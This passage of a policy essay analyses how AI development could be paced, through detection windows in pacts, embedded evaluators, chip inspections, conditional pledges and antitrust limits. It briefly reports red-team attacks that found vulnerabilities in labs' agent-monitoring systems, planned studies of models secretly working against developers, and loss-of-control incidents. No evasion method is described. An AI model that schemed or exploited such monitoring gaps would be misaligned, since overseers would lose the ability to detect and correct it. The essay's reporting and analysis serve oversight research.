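The AI Futures Project prefers the risk cap to the other options, even though it trusts it the least. The cap depends on competent assessors, whom companies will press to find their systems safe, and a badly run version could crowd out rules that are harder to manipulate. A government could also use it to punish a company it dislikes, because nobody can prove that an assessor's judgement was biased, whereas a compute floor applies to every company alike. Monthly caps also give companies little reason to do safety research that will help only years later.

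The simpler rules have loopholes. During a pause, companies could stockpile training data, and their engineers would keep finding ways to run existing models more cheaply. Under a minimum share for customers, a company could have an outside firm use its models to generate training data, then buy that data. The group would therefore forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on what their customers do.

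Readers of the AI Futures Project's proposals raised other problems. Restricting research to models at least nine months old would let capabilities build up without feedback from real use about whether the newer models are safe, and inspectors would struggle to decide when a model's training ended. The access assessors need is also voluntary at present. METR works inside Anthropic with the company's permission, which Anthropic could withdraw if a finding threatened to delay a training run. AI assessors would need a legal right of entry like the one bank examiners have.

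In the most detailed reply, a reader disputed the claim that the government could require pacing today. No existing statute mentions training runs or the allocation of computing power. The Defense Production Act lets the president make factories produce more, but not restrict what data centres do, and the Supreme Court recently ruled that emergency economic powers do not cover tariffs. The reader estimated that a new law, a new agency and the usual rule-making would take four to six years. In the AI Futures Project's own forecasts, AI fully automates software engineering between 2027 and 2030, so the rule could arrive after the takeoff it was meant to govern. Another reader answered that Congress has passed emergency laws within days, as it did after the attacks of September 2001.

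Such a law would probably be simple and hastily written, which favours rules that an inspector can check without measuring danger. The AI Futures Project wants government and companies to try out all its options beforehand, starting with the minimum share for published safety research. A trial could also provide evidence on how productive safety research is, which determines whether a ceiling and a deadline can both be met. A regulator could then tighten or relax its rule in response to the evidence, as under Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit.

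## Checking compliance and responding in time

A limit on speed restrains a developer only if somebody would notice a breach in time for a response to make a difference. This applies to both regulations and pacts between rivals. A regulator has to learn of a forbidden training run before the new model does irreversible harm, while a rival that threatens to race in return has to learn of the breach before falling too far behind.

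### How long a breach can stay hidden

Fudenberg and Koh calculate how much delay in detection a pact between two firms can withstand. In the basic version of their model, each firm sees immediately when the other speeds up, and the prospect of a race keeps both to the agreed pace. In a second version, a firm deploys new capabilities only after a fixed time *L*. Until then they earn nothing, pose no danger and are hidden from the rival. A firm that breaks the pact can therefore race for a time *L* before its rival reacts. By then it has a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*, where *g* is the speed of safety research, and it keeps that lead because the rival can't go faster than full speed.

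If the hazard is a constant *h*, breaking the pact is worth this multiple of the firm's current rate of profit:

*B*(*L*) = (1 − e^(−*kL*))/*k* + e^(−*kL*)/(*r* − *α* + *β* + *h*), where *k* = *r* − *α* + *βg* + *h*

The first term covers the period when the rival is still pacing, and the second covers the race that follows. In the middle range of hazards, where racing and pacing are both stable, the pact survives only if *L* is at most *L**, the delay at which breaking the pact is worth as much as keeping it.

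With the numbers used earlier (*α* = 2, *β* = 1, *r* = 3, *g* = 0.5) and a hazard of 0.7, *k* is 2.2 and *B*(*L*) = 0.4545 − 0.0842 × e^(−2.2*L*). Keeping the pact is still worth 0.4, and *B*(*L*) reaches that value when e^(−2.2*L*) is 0.648, so *L** is about 0.20 units of time. This figure is calculated from Fudenberg and Koh's formula and doesn't appear in their paper, and the model's unit of time doesn't correspond to any number of months. A hazard of 0.7 over 0.20 units gives a 13 percent chance of disaster, and the lead a cheat builds in that time makes its profits about 10 percent higher than in a level race.

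The same calculation for other hazards gives very different answers.

| Hazard | Longest delay the pact can survive |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None, because both firms prefer to race |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any |

Firms that disagree about the hazard will therefore also disagree about how quickly inspectors have to work. If one firm believes the hazard is 0.6 and another believes it is 0.9, the second will accept a delay nearly seven times as long.

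Real delays can be long. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found three unreleased models at Anthropic. One had finished training in July 2026, one in August to September, and one in September to October. The first had been finished for at least three months when METR published its report on 5 November. Anthropic's staff were already using such models to speed up their research. A cheat that could do the same would build a larger lead than in Fudenberg and Koh's model, which would shorten the tolerable delay. But hidden models can do damage, as OpenAI's did during testing in July, which makes cheating riskier for the cheat.

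Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for example through an evaluator who works inside the company. The rival would then learn of a breach sooner, so a firm would have less to gain from one.

### A follower that learns from the leader

The United States and China, unlike the two firms in that model, do not start level. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) asks how much time a leading country would have to respond to a secret advance by a follower. In Gan's model, the follower progresses through its own research and through diffusion, Gan's term for picking up ideas from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows down as the follower gets closer.

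Suppose the follower is 6 points behind and gains 1 point a month, 0.8 from diffusion and 0.2 from its own research. If the leader also keeps gaining 1 point a month, the follower stays six months behind. If the leader stops, the follower needs about twelve months to catch up rather than six, because diffusion slows as the gap narrows. By the time the gap has halved, diffusion adds only 0.4 points a month.

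Gan's full calibration also assumes that research speeds up as models improve, and gives nearly the same result. Diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress at the start and closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month. Nobody has measured that share. Gan derives it from the AI Futures Project's estimates of China's lag and catch-up time.

A leader that pauses alone must therefore restart within 12 months or lose its lead. If both countries pause, the pause can last longer. Gan calculates an 80 percent chance of catastrophe when both race, 29 percent when the leader alone pauses for a year, 27 percent when both pause for a year, and 7 percent when both pause for two years. The last figure depends on the assumption that the first country to finish its takeoff makes the other's development harmless, perhaps by intervening against it. If the follower's own takeoff remains dangerous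 after that, the chance of catastrophe is still 79 percent when both pause for two years.

### Why the time to respond shrinks

In the joint pause that Gan studies, both countries stop capability research but continue safety research and keep adding chips. The gap between them stays the same. Computing power doubles every six months, which doubles the speed of research every year, so the later a secret programme starts, the faster it closes the gap. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it started when the pause began, 8.6 months if it started a year later and 5.7 months if it started two years later.

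Gan defines the response window as this catch-up time minus any time the leader needs to restart its own programme. An inspection system that takes ten months to find a breach is fast enough on the first day of the pause, but a year later it would find the breach after the follower had overtaken the leader.

Whether a pact can last then depends on two conditions, which Gan expresses with a payoff for each outcome. A country gets 2.5 if both keep the pact and 1.0 in an open race. If it advances secretly and nobody responds in time, it gets 3.2 and its waiting rival gets 0.6.

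The first condition is that inspections deter cheating. If inspectors catch a country cheating in time, the other country restarts and the cheater faces an open race. With a probability *q* of being caught in time, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2*q*, which is no more than 2.5 if *q* is at least 32 percent. To reach that probability within a window of *w* months, inspectors must be able to detect a breach at a rate of at least 0.383/*w* per month.

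The second condition is that each country is willing to pay for monitoring. Each gains 1.5 from a pact compared with an open race, so it won't spend more than that on monitoring. Gan sets the cost at 27 times the monthly detection rate, so neither country will pay for a rate above 0.056 a month. That rate is enough for deterrence only if the window is at least 6.89 months.

| Months into the pause | Catch-up time, in months | Cost of enough monitoring | Worth paying, for a gain of 1.5? |
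|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

Catch-up time falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9, and from then on monitoring costs more than the pact is worth. Inspectors could still deter cheating at month 24, but both countries would rather race than pay for inspections. An outside observer would see no warning of this, because the capability gap would be the same as on the first day.

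Deterrence in this sense is a low standard. A breach at the start would take about 31 months to find on average, and a country that cheated would succeed 68 percent of the time. By Gan's formula, a government that wanted a 90 percent chance of catching a breach would need a detection rate of 0.19 a month at the start. That would cost about 5.2, three and a half times what either country gains from the pact.

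An authority that could punish cheating would not need to detect it as reliably. If it could cut the payoff of a country caught cheating from 1.0 to 0 without lowering the others' payoffs, then by Gan's numbers a 22 percent chance of being caught would be enough. The window could shrink to about 4.4 months, so the pact would last until about month 30. No such authority exists above the United States and China, but each could punish its own companies in this way.

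### What moves the date

Gan varies the inputs one at a time.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the pact is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
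| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 55 percent of the control at stake in an open race, not half | 10.8 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader and gains nothing from diffusion | Never |

Gan's pause lasts 36 months. After month 31.8, the pause would end before a cheat could catch up, so the calculation no longer applies. Reaching month 31.8 with monitoring at half the cost therefore doesn't mean that the pact fails then.

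Shared safety research helps because it makes keeping the pact safer without making cheating less dangerous. In Gan's takeoff model, it cuts the chance of catastrophe during a 36-month pause by about a third. Applying the same cut to the payoffs raises the value of the pact from 2.5 to 2.6 and shortens the necessary window to 5.4 months. Sharing the research remains worthwhile even if checking it makes monitoring up to 27 percent more expensive.

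More evenly matched rivals have less time to respond. A follower that is still six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months using only its own research. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and a pact could begin only if monitoring cost less than in the baseline. Half the baseline cost would be low enough. If two countries have the same capability, a secret programme in either is ahead from its first day, so Gan asks instead how large a lead would be decisive. If a decisive lead is 12 months of full-speed progress, the pact lasts until month 12.4, but if it is 6 months, the pact never starts.

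All these dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, and there is no evidence for how much each country values surviving or controlling the technology. Gan also assumes that the follower has 12 months to answer a breach by the leader throughout the pause. If that window shrinks too, and a leader's breach becomes decisive after 12 months of full-speed progress, the pact ends at month 12.4.

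Another assumption is that a country loses something important as soon as its rival passes the frozen frontier. In Gan's calibration, a leader that waited out the full 36 months while the follower cheated would still complete the takeoff first, at month 39.6. The follower's breach is therefore decisive only if the follower can use a temporary lead before then.

The payoffs also assume that an open race carries a 40 percent chance of catastrophe. In Gan's takeoff model the chance is 80 percent, and at that level a leader that discovered a breach would rather keep waiting than restart. Its threat to restart would not be believable, so no amount of monitoring would deter the follower. After 6.1 months of safety research, the risk from a race falls enough to make the threat believable, and the pact then works until month 10.4. If full-speed development carries only a 25 percent chance of catastrophe,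 the threat is believable from the start, but the pact is worth so little that it ends almost immediately. At half the monitoring cost, it would last until month 5.3.

These results are a problem for the AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which the United States and China would pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. A five-year pause is more than three times as long as the pact in Gan's main example can last. In Gan's equations, catch-up time falls only because research capacity grows, so one remedy would be a pact under which neither country added chips. In reality, better algorithms would still shorten catch-up time, though more slowly, and inspectors would find them much harder to count than chips.

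### Evaluators inside the companies

Cheap and fast detection therefore matters more than almost anything else in a pact. The possible checkers differ in what they can see and who controls them.

| Who checks | What they can see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators based inside a company | Training, unreleased models, staff | The company chooses them and sets their terms |
| A government inspectorate | Whatever the law lets it demand | Little legal power so far, and foreign companies are out of reach |
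| Rival developers | Mostly models already on sale | They gain from finding fault and from learning secrets |
| Monitors of chips and data centres | How much computing power exists, and where | They can't see how well a developer uses it |

Embedded evaluation has developed fastest. In an essay, Amodei called it the key step for making any pacing commitment verifiable, and cited the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks. Six days later, on 18 September, Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first partner. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

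METR followed on 15 October. Six of its employees have desks and company computers at Anthropic and can see roughly what the company's own risk assessment teams see, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Customer data, legally privileged documents and model architecture are off limits. METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing the redacted material.

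Anthropic plans three levels of access for evaluators. METR is at the highest level, and other evaluators get less access. Evaluators at the lowest level study a narrow question and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at that level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

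Each group gets only the internal material its task requires, which is less than an employee would see. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter writer thezvi welcomes the choice of partners but argues that this falls short of the employee-like access Sam Altman promised in September. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's promise.

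Apollo's six-person team will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

No company has agreed to a speed limit, so none of these evaluators is checking one. If they were, their schedules might be too slow. If a breach were reported only at the end of Apollo's four months, and the other side needed two more months to restart, the response would take six months. That fits easily within Gan's window at the start of a pause, but not within the 5.7 months that remain after two years. A pact would need evaluators who can report problems as soon as they find them.

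### What access has achieved

METR's work shows that outsiders with good access find problems. In March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October one employee each from METR and Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI, with similar results, according to METR.

KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* recounts that METR, in its eleven-week study of the acceleration at Anthropic, also compared the company's August risk report with a private version and other internal data. METR concluded that the public report had understated the acceleration, but about three months had passed by the time it published this conclusion.

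Even then the answer was imprecise. If a pact had limited developers to 1.5 times the earlier rate, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 could not have shown whether Anthropic had broken it. A rule on something easier to observe, such as whether a particular training run has started, would be much simpler to enforce.

Judging whether a model is safe is harder still. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results rarely reveal much about how a model will behave outside the test setting. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, added that evaluations become less accurate as AI systems grow more complex. A pact that let a developer proceed once evaluators had declared its model safe would depend on these less reliable judgements.

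### Doubts about independence

The companies choose their own evaluators and can end the arrangement. The week Anthropic announced METR's access, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. NDTV adds that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) includes independence among the company's criteria for an evaluator, which should hold no shares in the company it assesses and should not depend on it for money or operations. Accenture is an uneasy fit, partly because Anthropic will pay for its work. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) notes that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture and Anthropic have also run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI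 and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Accenture is too large to need Anthropic's fees, but a damaging report could hurt their joint business.

METR is in a stronger position. It is funded by donations, takes no payment for its assessments, and secured about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. But it discloses that it accepts free use of models from the companies it evaluates.

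Redaction limits how far anybody else can check the evaluators. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut most of the evidence METR had found most useful from METR's report on acceleration, and that the public therefore has to trust METR's judgement more than it should. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish accepted that this was a real drawback, but pointed out that the investigation began well before the embedded programme and was separate from it. The embedded team formally has stronger publication rights, but they will not be tested until it wants to publish something that Anthropic would prefer to keep quiet.

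A law could deal with part of this problem by preventing developers from withdrawing their consent to embedded evaluators. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes making such evaluators one of five elements of American legislation on frontier AI. Legislators would still have to decide who picks the evaluators and who pays them.

### Governments and rivals as checkers

Most government testing currently depends on companies' goodwill, which government inspectors would not need. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute have both tested Anthropic's safeguards under voluntary partnerships. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits these partnerships with improving the company's security.

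Officials have used compulsory powers mainly after things went wrong. The Federal Trade Commission has opened an inquiry into the whole industry, and California sued OpenAI in November. ITPro reports that the state's attorney general says the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. Courts and investigators can force a company to hand over documents that an invited evaluator might never see, but they take months or years, so they are better at punishing a breach than stopping one. An inspectorate with a permanent legal right of entry could be quick and hard to refuse. But it could act only within its own country, and neither Washington nor Beijing would readily let the other's officials into its best laboratories.

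Competitors have the strongest motive to catch a cheat, and can respond without anyone's help. OpenAI and Anthropic tried a mild form of mutual checking in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. They tested only models already on sale, and by the time OpenAI published its results on 27 August, it had launched GPT-5. Such checks can expose unsafe behaviour in products, but they would not reveal the hidden lead that breaks a pact in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Revealing that lead would require a company to show its unreleased models to its closest competitor, which could copy what it saw or exaggerate a fault to slow the company down.

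### Counting chips

Computing power is easier to inspect than research because chips are physical objects that fill large buildings. Under Plan A, as Gan summarises it, each country would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and developers would train models only in audited clusters.

In Gan's model, the number of chips a country could divert to a secret programme largely determines how quickly it could catch up, so the other side can use an accurate chip count to work out how long it has to respond. Counting chips also makes it possible to cap their number. Plan A adds audits because a count can't show whether a cluster is serving customers or training a new model.

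Gan assumes that such inspections work and considers only how valuable they would be. An American assessment of the START nuclear treaty, which Gan cites, divided verification into three tasks: collecting information, judging whether a violation matters, and having countermeasures ready in time. Chip counts help mostly with the first. Judging violations requires people who can tell a repaired server from a new training run, and having countermeasures ready requires a government that has decided in advance how it will respond.

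### When openness is itself a danger

Countries may also refuse inspection because it would make them less safe. Coe and Vaynman argued in 2020, as Gan notes, that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. An inspector who learns enough to be sure that a country isn't cheating may also learn things that would help its enemies.

AI has both military and commercial versions of this problem. Fudenberg and Koh mention proposals to maintain a US–China agreement by threatening to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centres. A complete register of chips would show an attacker where to strike. On the commercial side, Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from METR because evaluators may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic will sometimes share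 the architecture after internal approval if the stakes are high enough. METR keeps the embedded team's work from the team's METR colleagues, even those who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

Such precautions are reasonable because attackers target evaluators too. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. An evaluator that works inside several frontier developers would be an attractive target because attackers could use it to steal from all of them.

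Gan counts monitoring only as an expense and leaves out the danger that inspections will leak information, but the model can be used to estimate its size roughly. Halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. Leaks have the opposite effect, and by Gan's formula, inspections that made diffusion 10 percent faster would shorten the catch-up time by about 0.6 months. That is tolerable only if the inspectors find breaches much sooner than anyone else would.

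Evaluators could reduce the danger by telling rivals only whether a developer has kept to the limit, which would reveal almost nothing about how the developer builds its models. But the rivals would then have to limit their own development based on evidence they could not see, gathered by evaluators the developer had agreed to let in.

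## Promises that developers make to one another

No government yet limits how fast AI is developed, so developers that want to slow down together have to start by making promises to one another. These promises don't require a central authority, but they must give each developer a reason to keep them. The promises most likely to work may be illegal in the United States.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

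The leading developers publish policies on when they will hold a model back, and these policies make allowances for what competitors do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, lets the company relax its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and announce the adjustment publicly. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends some safeguards to the whole industry, which the company may adopt only if others do. Anthropic originally promised to stop unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind its models. According to theaimonitor's *The Voluntary Brake*, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy moved away from that hard stop towards roadmaps and reports.

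These conditions release a developer from its promise if its rivals are careless. Anthropic has since added a condition that works the other way, saying it expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, calls this statement remarkable mainly because it comes from a market leader offering to halt its most lucrative work.

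Developers can each promise to keep their safeguards only while the others keep theirs. This escape clause can deter carelessness, because the first developer to drop its safeguards releases all the others, and a developer that fears this has a reason to keep its own. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms use much the same threat to hold each other to pacing. But the company that wants to use the clause also judges whether a rival has triggered it, and commercial pressure makes it easy to conclude that the rival has.

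Whether a conditional offer is credible depends on how likely catastrophe is. A developer that promised to match a pacing rival would want to keep its promise in the second payoff table, where catastrophe is more likely, but would rather race in the first. Even so, if every developer promises to slow down once the others have, they can all keep racing indefinitely without breaking their promises.

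Outsiders have little power to hold a company to its safety policy, since the company can rewrite it. In a forum discussion of Anthropic's essay on self-improving AI, one reader suggested that an investor could pay $100 billion for the right to sue if the company breached or changed its policy within five years. That would make the policy a binding commitment, although the investor could later release the company from it in return for payment.

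### Pledges that wait for enough signatures

A pledge with a participation threshold avoids the problem of who goes first, because nobody has to slow down until enough others have signed. Suppose that five developers compete for 100 points, and that the chance of catastrophe is 50 percent if any of them races and zero if none does. If there is no catastrophe, each can expect 20 points when all go at the same speed, while a lone racer can expect 36 and the others 16 each. The pledge takes effect if at least four developers sign it, and otherwise all five race.

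| How many of the other four sign | Expected payoff from signing | Expected payoff from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| None, one or two | 10 | 10 |
| Three | 8 | 10 |
| Four | 20 | 18 |

If all five sign, none gains by withdrawing, because a developer that races alone gets 18 instead of 20. Nobody signing is also an equilibrium, since one signature changes nothing. The threshold makes this second equilibrium fragile, because a developer that signs alone loses nothing, while one that paces alone falls behind. But even a small drawback to signing, such as the risk of a lawsuit, would be enough to stop everyone from signing.

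If exactly four developers sign (the middle row of the table), they slow down while the fifth races, and they do worse than they would with no pledge. A developer that is sure three others will sign should therefore sign only if it thinks the fifth is at least 50% likely to sign.

Raising the threshold to five removes that risk, because signing can then never leave a developer worse off. It also makes the pledge work at lower levels of danger. At 20 percent, a lone racer would expect 28.8 points, so a pledge with a threshold of four could not keep all five developers in. With a threshold of five, the pledge fails if any developer stays out, and that developer gets 16 points instead of 20, so it prefers to sign. The drawback is that any developer can block the pledge or demand concessions for signing. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, for example, responded to the September call for a slowdown without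 endorsing it, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*. A threshold also can't stop a signatory from racing in secret, so the pledge has to end as soon as someone discovers a breach.

Environmental treaties have the same structure, since no authority stands above the states that sign them. Scott Barrett, an economist who set out the theory in the 1990s and in the book *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), calls a treaty self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. In the standard version, the amount by which each member's effort reduces the harm doesn't depend on what the others do. Suppose that each developer that paces gives each of the five developers, itself included, 4 points, but loses 10 points by doing so. Members of a pact of three then gain 2 points each. If one left, the other two would lose by continuing, so the pact would collapse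 and the leaver would lose its 2 points. A fourth developer gets 12 points by staying out and 6 by joining. The stable pact therefore has three members and produces a total gain of 30 points across all five developers, compared with 50 if all five paced.

If the benefit rises from 4 points to 6, the stable pact shrinks to two members, even though the gain from full cooperation doubles to 100. Barrett found more generally that self-enforcing treaties tend to attract few members when cooperation would achieve the most.

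A threshold of five seems to solve this case too, but only if the fifth developer believes the other four will keep to it. If the fifth refuses to sign, the others can each gain 6 by going ahead without it and nothing by giving up, so they will be tempted to lower the threshold. In the earlier example, the four would lose by going ahead, so their refusal to do so is believable. A demand for full participation is therefore more credible when one reckless developer can undo everyone else's caution.

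The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, got round the problem by penalising countries that stayed out. It came into force only when countries with at least two thirds of world consumption of the chemicals had joined, and members then restricted trade in them with non-members. Barrett attributes much of the protocol's success to the trade restrictions, because once enough countries had joined, the rest preferred to follow. AI developers could copy this by denying outsiders their safety research or spare computing power, but an American court might treat that as a boycott.

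### Sharing the winnings

Developers could also make losing the race less painful. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed a windfall clause, a company's promise to give away part of any profits that are enormous relative to the world economy. The promise costs little today, because no company knows whether it will ever earn so much.

In the first payoff table, where the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent, a developer that races against a pacing rival wins 90 of the 100 points if there is no catastrophe. If it had to hand over 27.5 of them, its expected payoff would fall from 72 to 50, and it would gain nothing by racing. Under the original clause the money goes to the public, which discourages racing just as much, provided that ordinary winnings stay below the level at which the clause applies. But only a payment to the loser makes it safer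 to pace when a rival may be racing. If that payment were 40 points, a developer facing a racing rival would do as well by pacing as by racing.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) restates Tan's model in a form that shows how equally two developers must share the value of a system. A developer can deploy a system worth *V* at a cost *I*. Deployment is safe with probability *π* and otherwise does damage *D* to both developers. The follower gets a share *S* of the value. Each developer wants to deploy first once *V* exceeds *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*π*), regardless of *D*, but deploying is worth the risk only once *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/((1 − *S*)*π*). Tan's suicide region is the range of *V* between these two thresholds.

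With *I* = 1, *D* = 10 and *π* = 0.5, the formulas give these values:

| Follower's share | Players race once *V* passes | Deployment is worth the risk once *V* passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 12 |
| 25% | 4 | 16 |
| 40% | 10 | 20 |
| 45.5% | 22 | 22 |

Sharing the windfall delays the race whatever the follower's share, but the dangerous range disappears only when the follower gets nearly half. When the follower gets 25 percent, the range is wider than with no sharing. A modest windfall clause might therefore delay the race without making it safe.

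Collecting the money is the harder problem, because the company that owes it would by then be among the most powerful organisations in the world. Sharing profits also doesn't share military power or the ability to shape the future, which may matter more to some developers than money. And a promise to pay rivals, unlike a promise to pay the public, looks like profit pooling, which the US Supreme Court condemned in 1969 in a case about two newspapers in Tucson.

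### A matchmaker that charges for cooperation

Kapelko's own proposal is to fund safety research from the gains of cooperation. An intermediary finds pairs of developers that would profit from sharing computing power, data or research results. It arranges the deal, checks compliance and charges a fee, which goes to alignment research. Participation is voluntary. Because the deals bring deployment closer, the research funded by the fee is meant to offset the danger they add.

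A deal multiplies the two developers' combined value, *Vᵢ* + *Vⱼ*, by *k*, and they split the gain equally. Kapelko sets three conditions for them to use the intermediary:

- The fee is lower than *s*, the cost of finding a partner and negotiating directly.
- The fee is lower than the joint gain, (*k* − 1)(*Vᵢ* + *Vⱼ*).
- Neither partner gains by going around the intermediary next time, because cheats lose access to all future deals.

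The last condition is usually easy to meet. If a developer makes one deal per period, earns 2 from it before the fee, and owes 0.5 as its half of the fee, cheating saves it 0.5 once and forfeits 1.5 in every later period. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the developer values the next period at less than a quarter of this one. A developer that expects to win the race within months might well discount the future that heavily.

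The fee should equal the expected damage that the deal adds:

*r* = *λ*e^(−*λτ*) × *D* × 2(*k* − 1)/*μ*

Here *λ* is the speed of learning in safety research, *τ* is the time available for that research before deployment, and *μ* is the rate at which the developers' value grows. The last factor is the time lost. If value grows by 10 percent a year and a deal adds 5 percent, the deal moves each developer half a year closer to deployment, or one year for the two together. The rest of the formula converts the lost time into expected damage.

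Kapelko concludes that joining is the dominant choice, because large developers gain far more from a deal than any moderate fee would cost them. But the formula's fee may not be moderate. If two developers are each worth *V*, the fee is below their joint gain only when *V* exceeds *λ*e^(−*λτ*)*D*/*μ*. The size of the gain from cooperating, *k* − 1, does not affect this condition, because a more valuable deal also does proportionally more harm.

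Suppose two developers are worth $1 trillion each and a catastrophe would cost $20 trillion, with *λ* = 0.2 a year, *τ* = 2 years and *μ* = 0.1 a year. A deal that adds 5 percent to their value earns them $100 billion between them, but the fee is about $2.7 trillion. They would join only if the catastrophe cost less than about $0.75 trillion, which is less than either company is worth. Even if *μ* were ten times as high, the fee would be nearly three times the gain. These inputs are illustrative, but the same conflict arises when the damage is large compared with the developers' own value, because they would reject a fee that covered the danger and accept only one that left most of it unpaid for. Deterring them may be the right result, since such deals do more harm than good, but it leaves the fund empty.

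Joining isn't strictly dominant either, because a developer gains nothing if no partner joins. Kapelko also omits what a developer loses when its partner gets stronger. If a leader worth 10 and a follower worth 2 split a gain of 1.2 equally, the leader grows by 6 percent and the follower by 30 percent. In a contest for first place, the leader might refuse the deal even if it had to give up nothing to join.

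### When the safety fund speeds up the race

Suppose that developers do join. The fund then has to make deployment safe before the leader deploys, and this becomes harder if some of the research it pays for also improves capabilities. Kapelko calls that share *ρ*. The rest of the money speeds up safety learning, while the leaked share makes the developers' value grow faster and so brings deployment forward. The fund can win only if *ρ* is below

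*ρ*(crit) = *τΓα* / (*τΓα* + *L***κ*)

where *α* measures how well money speeds up safety learning, *κ* how strongly leaked money speeds up capabilities, *Γ* how far the leader still is from deploying, and *L** how much safety learning is still missing. If *τΓα* is 2 and *L***κ* is 3, the limit is 40 percent. Above it, extra deals can't rescue the scheme, because each adds more speed than safety.

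That result is simplified by applying today's rate of safety learning to the whole period before deployment. When Kapelko instead lets safety knowledge build up over time, the scheme becomes more fragile. Quadrupling the number of deals then halves the time that safety research needs. But with any leakage, it eventually cuts the leader's time to deployment to a quarter, so beyond some size a larger fund does more harm than good.

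The calculation also omits the boost from the deals themselves. Ten deals that each add 5 percent would raise a developer's value by 63 percent, which brings deployment closer even if the research has no side effects. When the model in which knowledge builds up includes this boost, enough deals defeat the fund's purpose even without leakage.

Kapelko proposes that the intermediary keep *ρ* low by funding only projects whose results correlate weakly with general capability, and that it publish every decision. This rule is useful for anyone who funds safety research, but Kapelko admits that there is no accepted test for which interpretability research helps safety more than capabilities.

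### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, which weighs their benefits for competition against their harms. They condemn a few kinds "per se", without considering the justification, and agreements to restrict output are a standard example. A pact between competitors to develop AI more slowly could fall into that category.

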